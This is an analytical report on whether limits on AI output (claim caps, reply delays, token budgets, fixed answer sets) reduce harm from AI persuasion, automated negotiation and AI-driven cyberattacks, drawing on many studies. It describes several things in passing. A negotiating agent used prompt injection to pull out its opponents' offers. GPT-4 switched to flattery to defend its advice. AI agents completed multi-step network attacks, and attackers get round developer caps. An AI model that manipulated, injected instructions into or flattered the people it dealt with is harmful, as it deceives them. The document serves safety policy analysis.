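Changing someone's opinion is often only a step towards getting them to act, such as by voting, buying something or transferring money. Claim density explains much less of AI's effect on actions than of its effect on opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on the petition's website. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

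How much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it collected (0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second). How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with opinion change (0.87 and 0.85) but had no clear relation to signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

Giving people facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing their opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points (pp). Helping people plan when and how they would sign achieved 21.2 pp, leading them through a series of growing commitments 20.6 pp, and a free choice among all the strategies 23.7 pp. A cap on factual claims would not block a planning question like "Could you sign it tonight, after dinner?" because it contains no such claims.

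Correlations based on only eight or fifteen data points could easily miss a moderate relationship, and the fact-based strategy was still about two thirds as effective as the best one. Almost any persuasive conversation probably gets some people to sign, whatever it contains. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from those who did not. Limiting the number of claims would therefore do more to protect sceptics from being won over than to protect sympathisers from being persuaded to act.

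The donation study, the fourth of the 2026 experiments, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 points, a difference of 14.7 points, or about 15 pence per person.

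Information clearly contributed to this, because the researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. But participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, and the gaps were wider for helping them plan to give (15.0 points) and building their commitment (12.6) than for information about impact (10.3). These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of being convinced. The study also didn't test an AI with limited output, so nobody knows whether short, slow messages would have raised less money for the charity.

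Models can shift from facts to other persuasion techniques without being told to. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants who questioned GPT-4's business advice. GPT-4 first answered with more statistics, and when the consultants kept questioning it, it turned to apologies, flattery and reassurance without changing its recommendation. GPT-4 is an old model, but a cap on factual claims would favor an earlier switch to flattery in any model.

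### Capping claims or checking them

Blocking false claims instead of limiting the total number of claims would do little to reduce persuasion, even though a developer that can count claims has already done much of the work of checking them. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number.

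Making false claims does not seem to give a persuader any special advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers told a model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from all the conditions together, where inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

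In the most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate. The curve from the 2026 data suggests that a filter that deleted these claims would reduce persuasion by about 1.3 percentage points. If the model replaced them with true claims, persuasion might not fall at all. The filter would also let through a one-sided selection of true facts.

The case for checking a persuader's claims is that people can't do it themselves. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports the effect described in its title. The quiz-takers in the study by Liu and colleagues were more alert. Their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6%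 to 60.5% after an exchange in which it argued for the wrong answer while they stayed confident of the right one. But they sometimes knew the answers, which is rarer in an argument about pension policy.

The choice between checking accuracy and imposing a cap depends on what the developer is trying to prevent. If the harm is that people believe false things, checking accuracy is better, and it keeps useful information that a cap would remove. A cap makes sense where the influence itself is the problem, as when one campaign can argue with millions of voters in the week before an election. It might also improve accuracy, because a model with room for only six claims doesn't have to resort to dubious ones.

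Telling people what the chatbot is for may reduce persuasion more than either measure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants a notice that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, along with the instructions themselves. The chatbot's effect fell from 12.6 points to 6.3, even though the chatbot was the same and these participants chatted with it for slightly longer. That is a larger reduction than the 4.2 pp from slowing the AI down, and it takes nothing out of the conversation. A label that said only that they were talking to an AI made no difference. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose also depends on the operator being honest, which a scammer won't be.

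## Reply speed in negotiations and automated markets

When researchers slowed an AI to human speed, it became less persuasive, but the delay itself probably caused little of that loss. Delay could matter more in negotiations, where a rival may reply first, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one simulated market. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that caps an AI negotiator's output and measures the effect on the deal, so the case for limits here is inferred from studies of other things.

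### Why a quick reply can be worth money

A buyer who takes the first acceptable offer never sees the later ones, so the first seller to make an acceptable offer wins, even if a slower one would have charged less. A fast party can also make and revise more offers. In ten minutes, a negotiator that needs one second per offer could make 600, while one that needs a minute could make ten. Taking turns removes most of this advantage, because neither side can make a new offer until the other has answered.

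The advantage returns when one party bargains with many others at once. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Walmart, which uses an automated system to negotiate with more suppliers than its staff could handle individually. A speed limit on each conversation would not remove this advantage, but a cap on total output across all conversations might.

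Speed may also decide who names the first price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that final agreements between AI agents depended heavily on the opening figures and much less on what each side valued. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that in bargaining over a camera, a higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price, and the average price was lower when the buyer opened. But the experimenters decided who opened, and speed gives this advantage only where anyone may open.

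### A simulated market that favoured the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents bought and sold on behalf of invented customers and businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants and building contractors, and a typical customer wanted crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive order proposals and pay.

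An order had to meet every requirement to be worth anything. The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of a satisfied request, *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it does not, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, buying them for $10 at the right restaurant gives 22 − 10 = $12. Buying them for $10 at a restaurant without live music gives −$10, so an agent that accepts an offer without checking can do real damage.

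To look for bias, the researchers used three identical businesses and varied their positions in the search results. They also recorded whether the customer's agent bought from the first, second or third business to send a proposal. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, the company's summary of the project, gives these shares:

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
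| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Another small model, Qwen3-14b, completed no purchases in this test. In the weakest preference that Bansal and colleagues report, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Overall, they describe a 10–30-fold advantage for whoever responds first.

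That multiple is less reliable than it looks. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each model probably made only about 15 purchases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then have bought from the first seller 14 times and from the third once, a ratio of 14. If one more purchase had gone to the third seller instead of the first, the ratio would have been 6.5. The evidence for the preference itself is much stronger, since a model choosing at random would buy from the first seller about five times out of 15.

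Bansal and colleagues also say that the advantage favours "response speed over quality", which goes beyond what they tested, because they describe no trial in which a later proposal was better. A buyer choosing among identical sellers loses nothing by taking the first offer. The experiment does show that the agents seldom waited to find out whether later offers were better, which is worrying in a market where they might be.

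Another of their experiments gives some indication of how much customers lose when agents accept early proposals. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total utility fell for every model tested. It fell from about 1,800 to 600 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 1,850 to 1,700 for GPT-4.1. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents who contact more unsuitable businesses are more likely to get a poor early proposal and accept it. But Claude Sonnet 4 also often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted, so accepting early proposals is only part of the explanation.

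### Newer models and list order

Across its experiments, the project tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three small open-weight models. Companies have since replaced all the commercial models with much stronger ones, and a preference this crude could well have weakened.

Later studies confirm that order affects AI buyers, although they mostly test the order of options in a list rather than who answers first. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave five models pairs of identical listings for software tools. The first-listed tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's, although Claude favoured the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that AI shoppers strongly favour early options. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, requires a model to pass a check for order effects before its preferences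 count as measurable.

These results are slightly at odds with the original experiment, in which the strongest models showed almost no preference for any position in the search results. List order may matter more when a model has to choose from the list without talking to the sellers first. None of this is a replication of the first-proposal result, which would be cheap to test again with current models.

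### 180,000 bargains at one speed

The largest study of AI negotiation is the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran in February 2025. The 278 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another 180,098 times. The preliminary round had 64,262 negotiations over a used table, and the final had 115,836 over a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions and not from one agent being quicker, and the competition did not directly test the effect of speed.

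The researchers had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests). Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the rental negotiation, where the average was 1,900 points, an agent rated 20 points higher on warmth earned about 90 more points per negotiation. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, it earned about 36 fewer. Dominant agents got slightly better prices for the chair, about $1.20 more for 20 extra points of dominance. The two traits together were weak predictors of any single result, explaining only about 1% of the variation in rental points and less in the other negotiations.

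Warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves. Walsh reports this caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

Positivity, gratitude and question-asking in the messages were associated with reaching deals. The researchers also measured message length but do not highlight it. Warmer agents wrote slightly longer messages, by about one word for every 20 points of warmth, which is too small a difference to suggest that warmth works through message length.

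Longer conversations were much more likely to end without a deal. The disagreement probably causes the length, because negotiators who can't agree keep talking, so a limit on turns would only make them fail sooner. The judges also rewarded agents for finishing in few messages, which gave participants a reason to write agents that kept negotiations short.

A cap on total tokens would have to be extremely low to affect negotiations like these. In the researchers' cost estimates, a chair negotiation used about 656 output tokens and a rental negotiation about 1,165. A cap of 64,000 tokens would allow nearly a hundred chair negotiations.

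Two of the most successful agents relied on methods that a limit on visible text would barely affect. One worked through its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before making offers, and kept this reasoning hidden. Another used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal the offers they were prepared to make. Prompt injection here means putting instructions to the opposing model in an ordinary message, which takes a sentence or two. This agent was among the best at claiming value, but its opponents' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 12%.

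### Bargaining with numbers only

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a negotiator with capped output. In it, models bargained over a house either in free text or by exchanging only numbers. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so an even split would be $230,000. Each model played both sides of 100 negotiations. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same house.

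| Negotiators | Median price, free text | Median price, numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

Removing every word is a far stricter limit than the 51-word messages in the persuasion experiment, yet it moved the median price by at most $500. On its face, this suggests that talk has very little effect in a negotiation over price.

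There is good reason to doubt that reading. Both sides lost the ability to argue in words at the same time and were the same model, so any benefit from arguing well would have largely cancelled out. A safety limit would restrict one side while the other talks freely, which Shah and colleagues didn't test. Their models were also small and poor at the task. Two of them settled at the seller's minimum in both formats, so the median price could not fall.

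### Delaying one seller or collecting the offers

If the danger is that the fastest seller wins regardless of price, a market could slow that seller down or hold all offers for a fixed time before letting the buyer choose. These remedies have different effects. Suppose a fast seller offers a product for $100 after 1 second, a slow seller offers it for $90 after 10 seconds, and the buyer's agent takes the first acceptable offer it sees.

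| Rule | Fast seller's offer arrives | Slow seller's offer arrives | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 s | 10 s | $100 |
| Delay the fast seller by 5 s | 6 s | 10 s | $100 |
| Delay the fast seller by 15 s | 16 s | 10 s | $90 |
| Hold all offers for 30 s | 30 s | 30 s | $90, if the agent compares them |

Delaying one seller changes the outcome only if the delay exceeds the nine-second gap between the offers, in which case the other seller's offer arrives first. If the prices were reversed, the 15-second delay would make the buyer pay $100 instead of $90. With the 30-second window, the buyer gets the lower price in both cases, and the market operator doesn't have to know which seller is an AI or how fast it is. Delaying every seller equally wouldn't change the outcome, because the offers would arrive in the same order.

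The window delays the buyer by 29 seconds, which is a short wait for $10. However, the debaters in the persuasion experiment took about 95 seconds to write a reply, so a human seller at that pace would miss the deadline. For people to compete with AI sellers, the window would need to be several minutes or longer, which would be inconvenient for someone ordering lunch.

The window works only if the agent compares the offers when they arrive together, and the studies of list order give some reason to doubt that it will. *Advertising to Agents* recommends randomising the order of listings. This would be fairer to sellers, since each would come first equally often, but with two sellers, an agent that habitually picks the first item would still miss the better price half the time. Offers should also stay sealed until the window closes. Otherwise a fast seller could wait for the $90 offer and bid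 $89 at the last moment, though the buyer would then pay $1 less.

None of this helps in a negotiation with only one other party, such as one between an employee and an employer, because there are no rival offers to collect. A limit on speed or length would have to work by weakening the AI's side of the conversation, and there is even less evidence for that effect.

### What stock exchanges have learned

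Stock exchanges have the same problem on a much shorter timescale. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. This "speed bump" works because the exchange exempts its own price updates, which can then take effect before a fast trader exploits an out-of-date price. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a different solution, the frequent batch auction, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together at one price. They studied brief price gaps between two investments that track the same American share index. Traders spent heavily to become faster, and the typical gap shrank from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

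Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured high-frequency trading races on the London Stock Exchange. They found that each large company's shares had about one race a minute and that races made up about 20% of trading volume. They estimated that ending the races would cut by 17% what investors lose to the gap between buying and selling prices, though they calculated this figure rather than observing it after an exchange changed its rules.

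The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because traders in these races compete to exploit a price that everyone can see is out of date, while the agents in Microsoft's market didn't wait for a second offer. Batching should help in both cases, since it removes the reward for being slightly faster. It would also be easy to test with AI buyers. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) already uses a simulated market in which an agent receives all of a round's messages at once. Microsoft has published the code for its marketplace, where every proposal passes through a central server. A researcher could therefore hold the proposals for 30 seconds, make one of the late ones cheaper, and see whether the agents choose it.

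## Token budgets and cyberattacks

The evidence for judging a token cap is much stronger for cyberattacks than for negotiation, because researchers have tested AI hackers with many different token budgets. The most detailed results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A smaller budget makes an AI agent a weaker attacker, sometimes much weaker. But newer models do more with the same number of tokens, so a cap that works today may lose most of its effect in about a year.

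### Why break-ins reward persistence

An attempt to break into a computer usually has a clear result, because the agent either gains access or doesn't. If it fails, it can study the error, change something and try again, and as long as nobody notices, it has used up only tokens. Someone trying to win over a voter gets no such clear result and can't restart the conversation.

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

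1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. A cap that cut an attacker from 200 attempts to 50 would still leave them with better than even odds.

Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may learn from a failure or keep repeating it. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on hacking challenges under spending limits and found that a larger budget typically let them explore for longer and gave them more chances to recover from false starts. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, extra tokens helped most where agents could check their own work, as in code, mathematics and hacking. On the study's medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget.

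Larger attacks also take many steps. An agent that has entered one machine may need to work through many more before it reaches its target, and each step uses tokens. If the budget runs out before then, the attack stops.

### What a bigger budget buys

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, gave models isolated hacking puzzles in which an agent proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

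AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time on 2 million tokens and might reach 30% on 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If each doubling adds the same amount, cutting the budget from 50 million to 25 million tokens lowers the attacker's success rate by only about 5.4 points, the same as cutting it from 4 million to 2 million. As with factual claims in persuasion, a developer has to cut the budget very deeply to get a large effect.

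Older models gained much less from large budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reanalysed AISI's results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern on four benchmarks. Agents improved from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but each tenfold increase eventually added less, until starting a new session helped more than continuing the old one. Past that point, a limit on each session does little to hinder an attacker who can open another.

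AISI has also built whole simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one, "The Last Ones", an agent attempts a 32-step attack on a company network that ends with stealing data from a protected database. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Cutting the budget back to 10 million would therefore remove at most 37% of an agent's progress (1 − 1/1.59).

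A cap does more to prevent complete attacks than partial ones. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. In the earlier study, the best run reached step 22, which AISI equated to about 6 of the 14 hours it then estimated a human expert would need for the whole range. AISI has since raised that estimate to about 20 hours. Against a real company, an attack that stopped at step 22 could already have done serious damage.

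Later models completed The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. McFadyen and colleagues found that Mythos Preview's progress levelled off before it used up its budget of 100 million tokens, so a cap near that figure would barely have affected its progress.

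Real networks can be much larger than these simulated ones, so attacks on them may need bigger token budgets. *RangeFactory* (2026) compared versions of the same simulated attack with and without a large surrounding network. The larger network raised the typical number of tool calls by 51–74% and lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points. If tokens rise in proportion to tool calls, an attack that needs 30 million tokens on a small network would need about 45–52 million on a large one.

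### Most of the tokens are probably read, not written

McFadyen and colleagues state that AISI's budgets cover input, output and reasoning tokens together, but give no breakdown. The split between input and output matters because an agent rereads its history at each step, which adds to the input.

Suppose an agent writes 600 tokens at each step and its history averages 60,000 tokens. A budget of 50 million tokens, counting both input and output, then lasts about 825 steps, over which the agent writes about 500,000 tokens, or 1% of the total. If a developer capped output alone at 50 million tokens, this agent could run about a hundred times as long as in the test.

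AISI's newest results also suggest that models read most of these tokens rather than write them. In a test described below, the typical successful run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, or about 1,300 tokens a second. That is much faster than a model normally writes, unless many copies were working at once. An output limit based on AISI's figures should therefore start from a far smaller number.

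### How long a fixed cap would last

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI estimates that frontier models have a time horizon at 80% success of about 14 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens and about 2 hours with 2.5 million. By these estimates, a developer who cut a frontier agent's budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million would reduce its time horizon to about a seventh.

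The reduction doesn't last, because newer models accomplish more on the same budget. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. To get from 2 hours back to 14, they have to double log₂(14/2) = 2.8 times, which takes

4.7 × 2.8 ≈ 13 months.

After that, a new model limited to 2.5 million tokens would be as capable as today's best model on 50 million. The answer depends mainly on the doubling time, and AISI's estimate of that has moved a lot:

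| Doubling time used | Months | Months until the cut is undone |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 | 13 |
| Lowest estimate after leaving out one model | 4.1 | 12 |
| Highest estimate after leaving out one model | 5.0 | 14 |
| AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 | 22 |

Thirteen months may well be too long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than the 4.7-month trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether their results marked a new trend or a single jump. AISI estimated that six of its puzzles would take an expert at least eight hours. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. These results are hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon at the frontier. The cap may already have lost much of its effect on the strongest models.

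The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because the longest puzzle in the suite took only 12 hours when AISI published its trend. Six long puzzles, with few timed human attempts among them, are weak evidence for either number.

The results from The Last Ones are a useful check because they don't rely on human completion times. The average number of steps completed on 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gain of 0.45 steps a month. A tenfold larger budget would add at most 59%, or 5.8 steps, to the Opus 4.6 average. At the earlier pace, newer models would gain as many steps in about 13 months. The close match with the first calculation is partly luck, but both results are closer to a year than to a month or a decade.

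A cap could still hold back newer models more than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If it doubles every 4.7 months with the small budget and every 2.9 months with the large one, then after 13 months the capped horizon will be 14 hours and the uncapped one about 300 hours. The cap would then reduce the horizon by a factor of more than 20, up from 7 at the start. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why a cap might still be worth having after it no longer keeps models at a safe level. To keep them at that level, the developer would have to lower the cap with each new model.

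### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI announced results on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs.

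| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The cost of a typical success fell by 61% from one model to the next. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million would have stopped it. That cap might not have stopped the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the same cost per token, the fastest run would have used about 22 million tokens, fewer than any model had needed to finish the much easier Last Ones range in AISI's earlier tests.

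In other tests, too, newer models succeeded at lower cost or with fewer tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's successful runs on Irregular's own benchmark were substantially cheaper than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, although most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's figures for a reverse-engineering test, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% within four attempts using about a quarter of Sol's output tokens. AISI notes, however, that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks.

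GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, so a large budget doesn't always make up for a lack of skill. A token cap has the most effect on models that are good enough to succeed eventually but not quickly.

Kassianik and colleagues measured this directly by reviewing completed runs and counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures. The agents attempted 39 puzzles from hacking competitions and were not told their budgets.

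| Model | Solved with the full budget | Solved within $0.80 | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 55.6% | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.3% | 76.1% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 91.5% | 2.6 |

Under the cap, Claude Opus 4.8 lost a quarter of its successes, while GPT-5.5, the best of the three, lost almost none. So the same limit can greatly restrict one model and barely affect another, even among models of a similar generation.

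In the same study, refusals affected success rates far more than spending did. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and solved nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and solved 9.4%. After the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol solved 87.2%, though Kassianik and colleagues warn that other things may have changed between the two runs. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, never refused.

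### Turning a budget into a delay

A cap on total tokens can stop a cyberattack that a rate limit would only delay. At one million tokens a day, an attack that needs 30 million takes 30 days. OpenAI's cheapest paid tier allows a million tokens a minute, so the same number of tokens could in principle take half an hour.

| Tokens needed | At 1 million a minute | At 1 million an hour | At 1 million a day |
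|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 hours | 2.5 days |
| 30 million | 30 minutes | 30 hours | 30 days |
| 73.1 million (GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy) | 73 minutes | 3 days | 73 days |

An agent couldn't finish in the times given for the fastest rate, because it also has to wait for its commands to run. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged about 4.7 million tokens an hour, so a cap has to be well below that rate to slow such an agent much.

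Whether 30 days would help depends on how quickly an organisation installs security fixes. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, now wants organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Thirty days is ample time for an organisation that can do this to close a newly discovered hole, but it would not help one that has ignored a fix for a year.

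Delay could also make an attack harder to notice. Fast, large-scale AI-driven attacks generate many suspicious events that defenders can track. The same attack spread over a month would produce far fewer per hour. No one seems to have tested whether defenders catch slow AI attackers more or less often than fast ones.

The developer may be better able than the victim to use the time gained by slowing an attack, because every token passes through its servers. Suppose a monitoring system has a 5% chance of detecting an attack each day. If each day's chance is independent, the chance of detecting it within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. That figure is too high if the attacker has found a way to disguise the attack, since a disguise that works one day will probably work the next. Even so, slowing an account that the developer is reviewing seems much more useful than slowing everyone and hoping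 that victims notice.

When an attack runs out of tokens, a second attack with its own budget may be able to continue from where the first stopped, unless someone has repaired the damage. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system.

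### What the tests leave out

AISI chose its token budgets to make tests affordable and comparable, not as a safeguard. It kept the 2.5-million-token limit because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate time horizons. A cap used as a safeguard would operate under different conditions, some of which would make it more effective and others less.

The biggest omission from these tests is an active defender. The Last Ones is a small, undefended network, and the agent starts with access to it. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but Zorz lists several weaknesses: no security team responded to the attack, AISI had turned off one Windows protection, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

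A defender who keeps removing the agent from the system would force it to repeat work, so each success would take more tokens and a cap would be more effective than the tests suggest. But a good defender might stop the attack whatever the token budget. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders because passive targets have become too easy for models.

Human help could have the opposite effect. AISI did not measure how much its models could assist a skilled attacker, who might save tokens by telling the agent where to look. In *RangeFactory*, all four models did much better when told which services to attack and what was wrong with them. A tight budget might therefore hinder a novice much more than an expert. However, Sperisen and colleagues found that novices don't need a large budget for simpler targets. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved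 each of their challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People with 2025 chatbots had found the harder challenges very difficult, even with eight hours.

An attacker who knows the limit can also plan for it, for example by trying the most promising targets first. When researchers limited a persuader to short messages, it gave more facts per word. A capped hacking agent might also learn to do more with fewer tokens. If so, estimating a cap's effect by cutting off runs made without one would overstate how well the cap works.

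### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2026, NCSC officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a CyberScoop article, reports that they found the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but not novel. The attackers exploited known weaknesses that organisations should already have fixed. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the tools gave the typical attacker "no new capability". In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

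Cyberattacks seem a good case for output limits because the extra danger comes mainly from volume. Johnson writes that as AI tools get cheaper, attackers face no meaningful financial or resource constraints on their choice of victims. A cap would restore some constraint. Someone limited to 100 million tokens a month, attacking targets that need 30 million each, could complete only three attacks and would have to choose among victims.

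Attackers can get around developers' token caps. The NCSC attributes the change to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell access to commercial models without permission. Developers' caps don't apply to open-weight models, and resellers can spread one customer's work over many accounts. Some of these attacks need little time. In one against a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes, according to an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike.

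A cap on the strongest commercial models would matter more for attacks that cheaper models can't yet carry out, such as those on networks as well protected as Zero Energy. These attacks are also likely to need the largest token budgets, so it would be easier to set a limit that stops them without stopping most ordinary work. However, British organisations are mostly reporting other kinds of attack, and the NCSC judged that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

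## Restricting an untrusted system to a few possible answers

A hacking agent on a token budget can still write anything until the budget runs out. A developer who doesn't trust a model at all can set a much stricter limit by letting it only pick from a short, fixed list of answers. This limit can come with a mathematical guarantee that holds however capable the model is. But the guarantee depends on facts about the list that are hard to establish, and the restriction rules out most of what people use AI for.

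### Counting leaked bits in the 1980s

The idea of making a channel safer by narrowing it predates modern AI. In the 1980s, military computers often held secrets at several levels of classification, and a hostile program might pass some of them to a user without clearance. The US Department of Defense (1985), in its criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems, used the term "covert channel" for any route a program could use to transfer information in violation of the system's security rules. For example, one program might write to a storage location that another can read, or vary its use of the machine so that the other can detect a change in response times.

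The standard measured these channels in bits per second. A bit is a yes-or-no choice, so *b* bits can distinguish 2ᵇ messages. The department called rates above 100 bits per second "high", because many terminals ran at about that rate, and considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. The department also wanted administrators to be able to audit channels that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. It did not ask designers to close every channel, since narrowing one often slows the computer for legitimate users.

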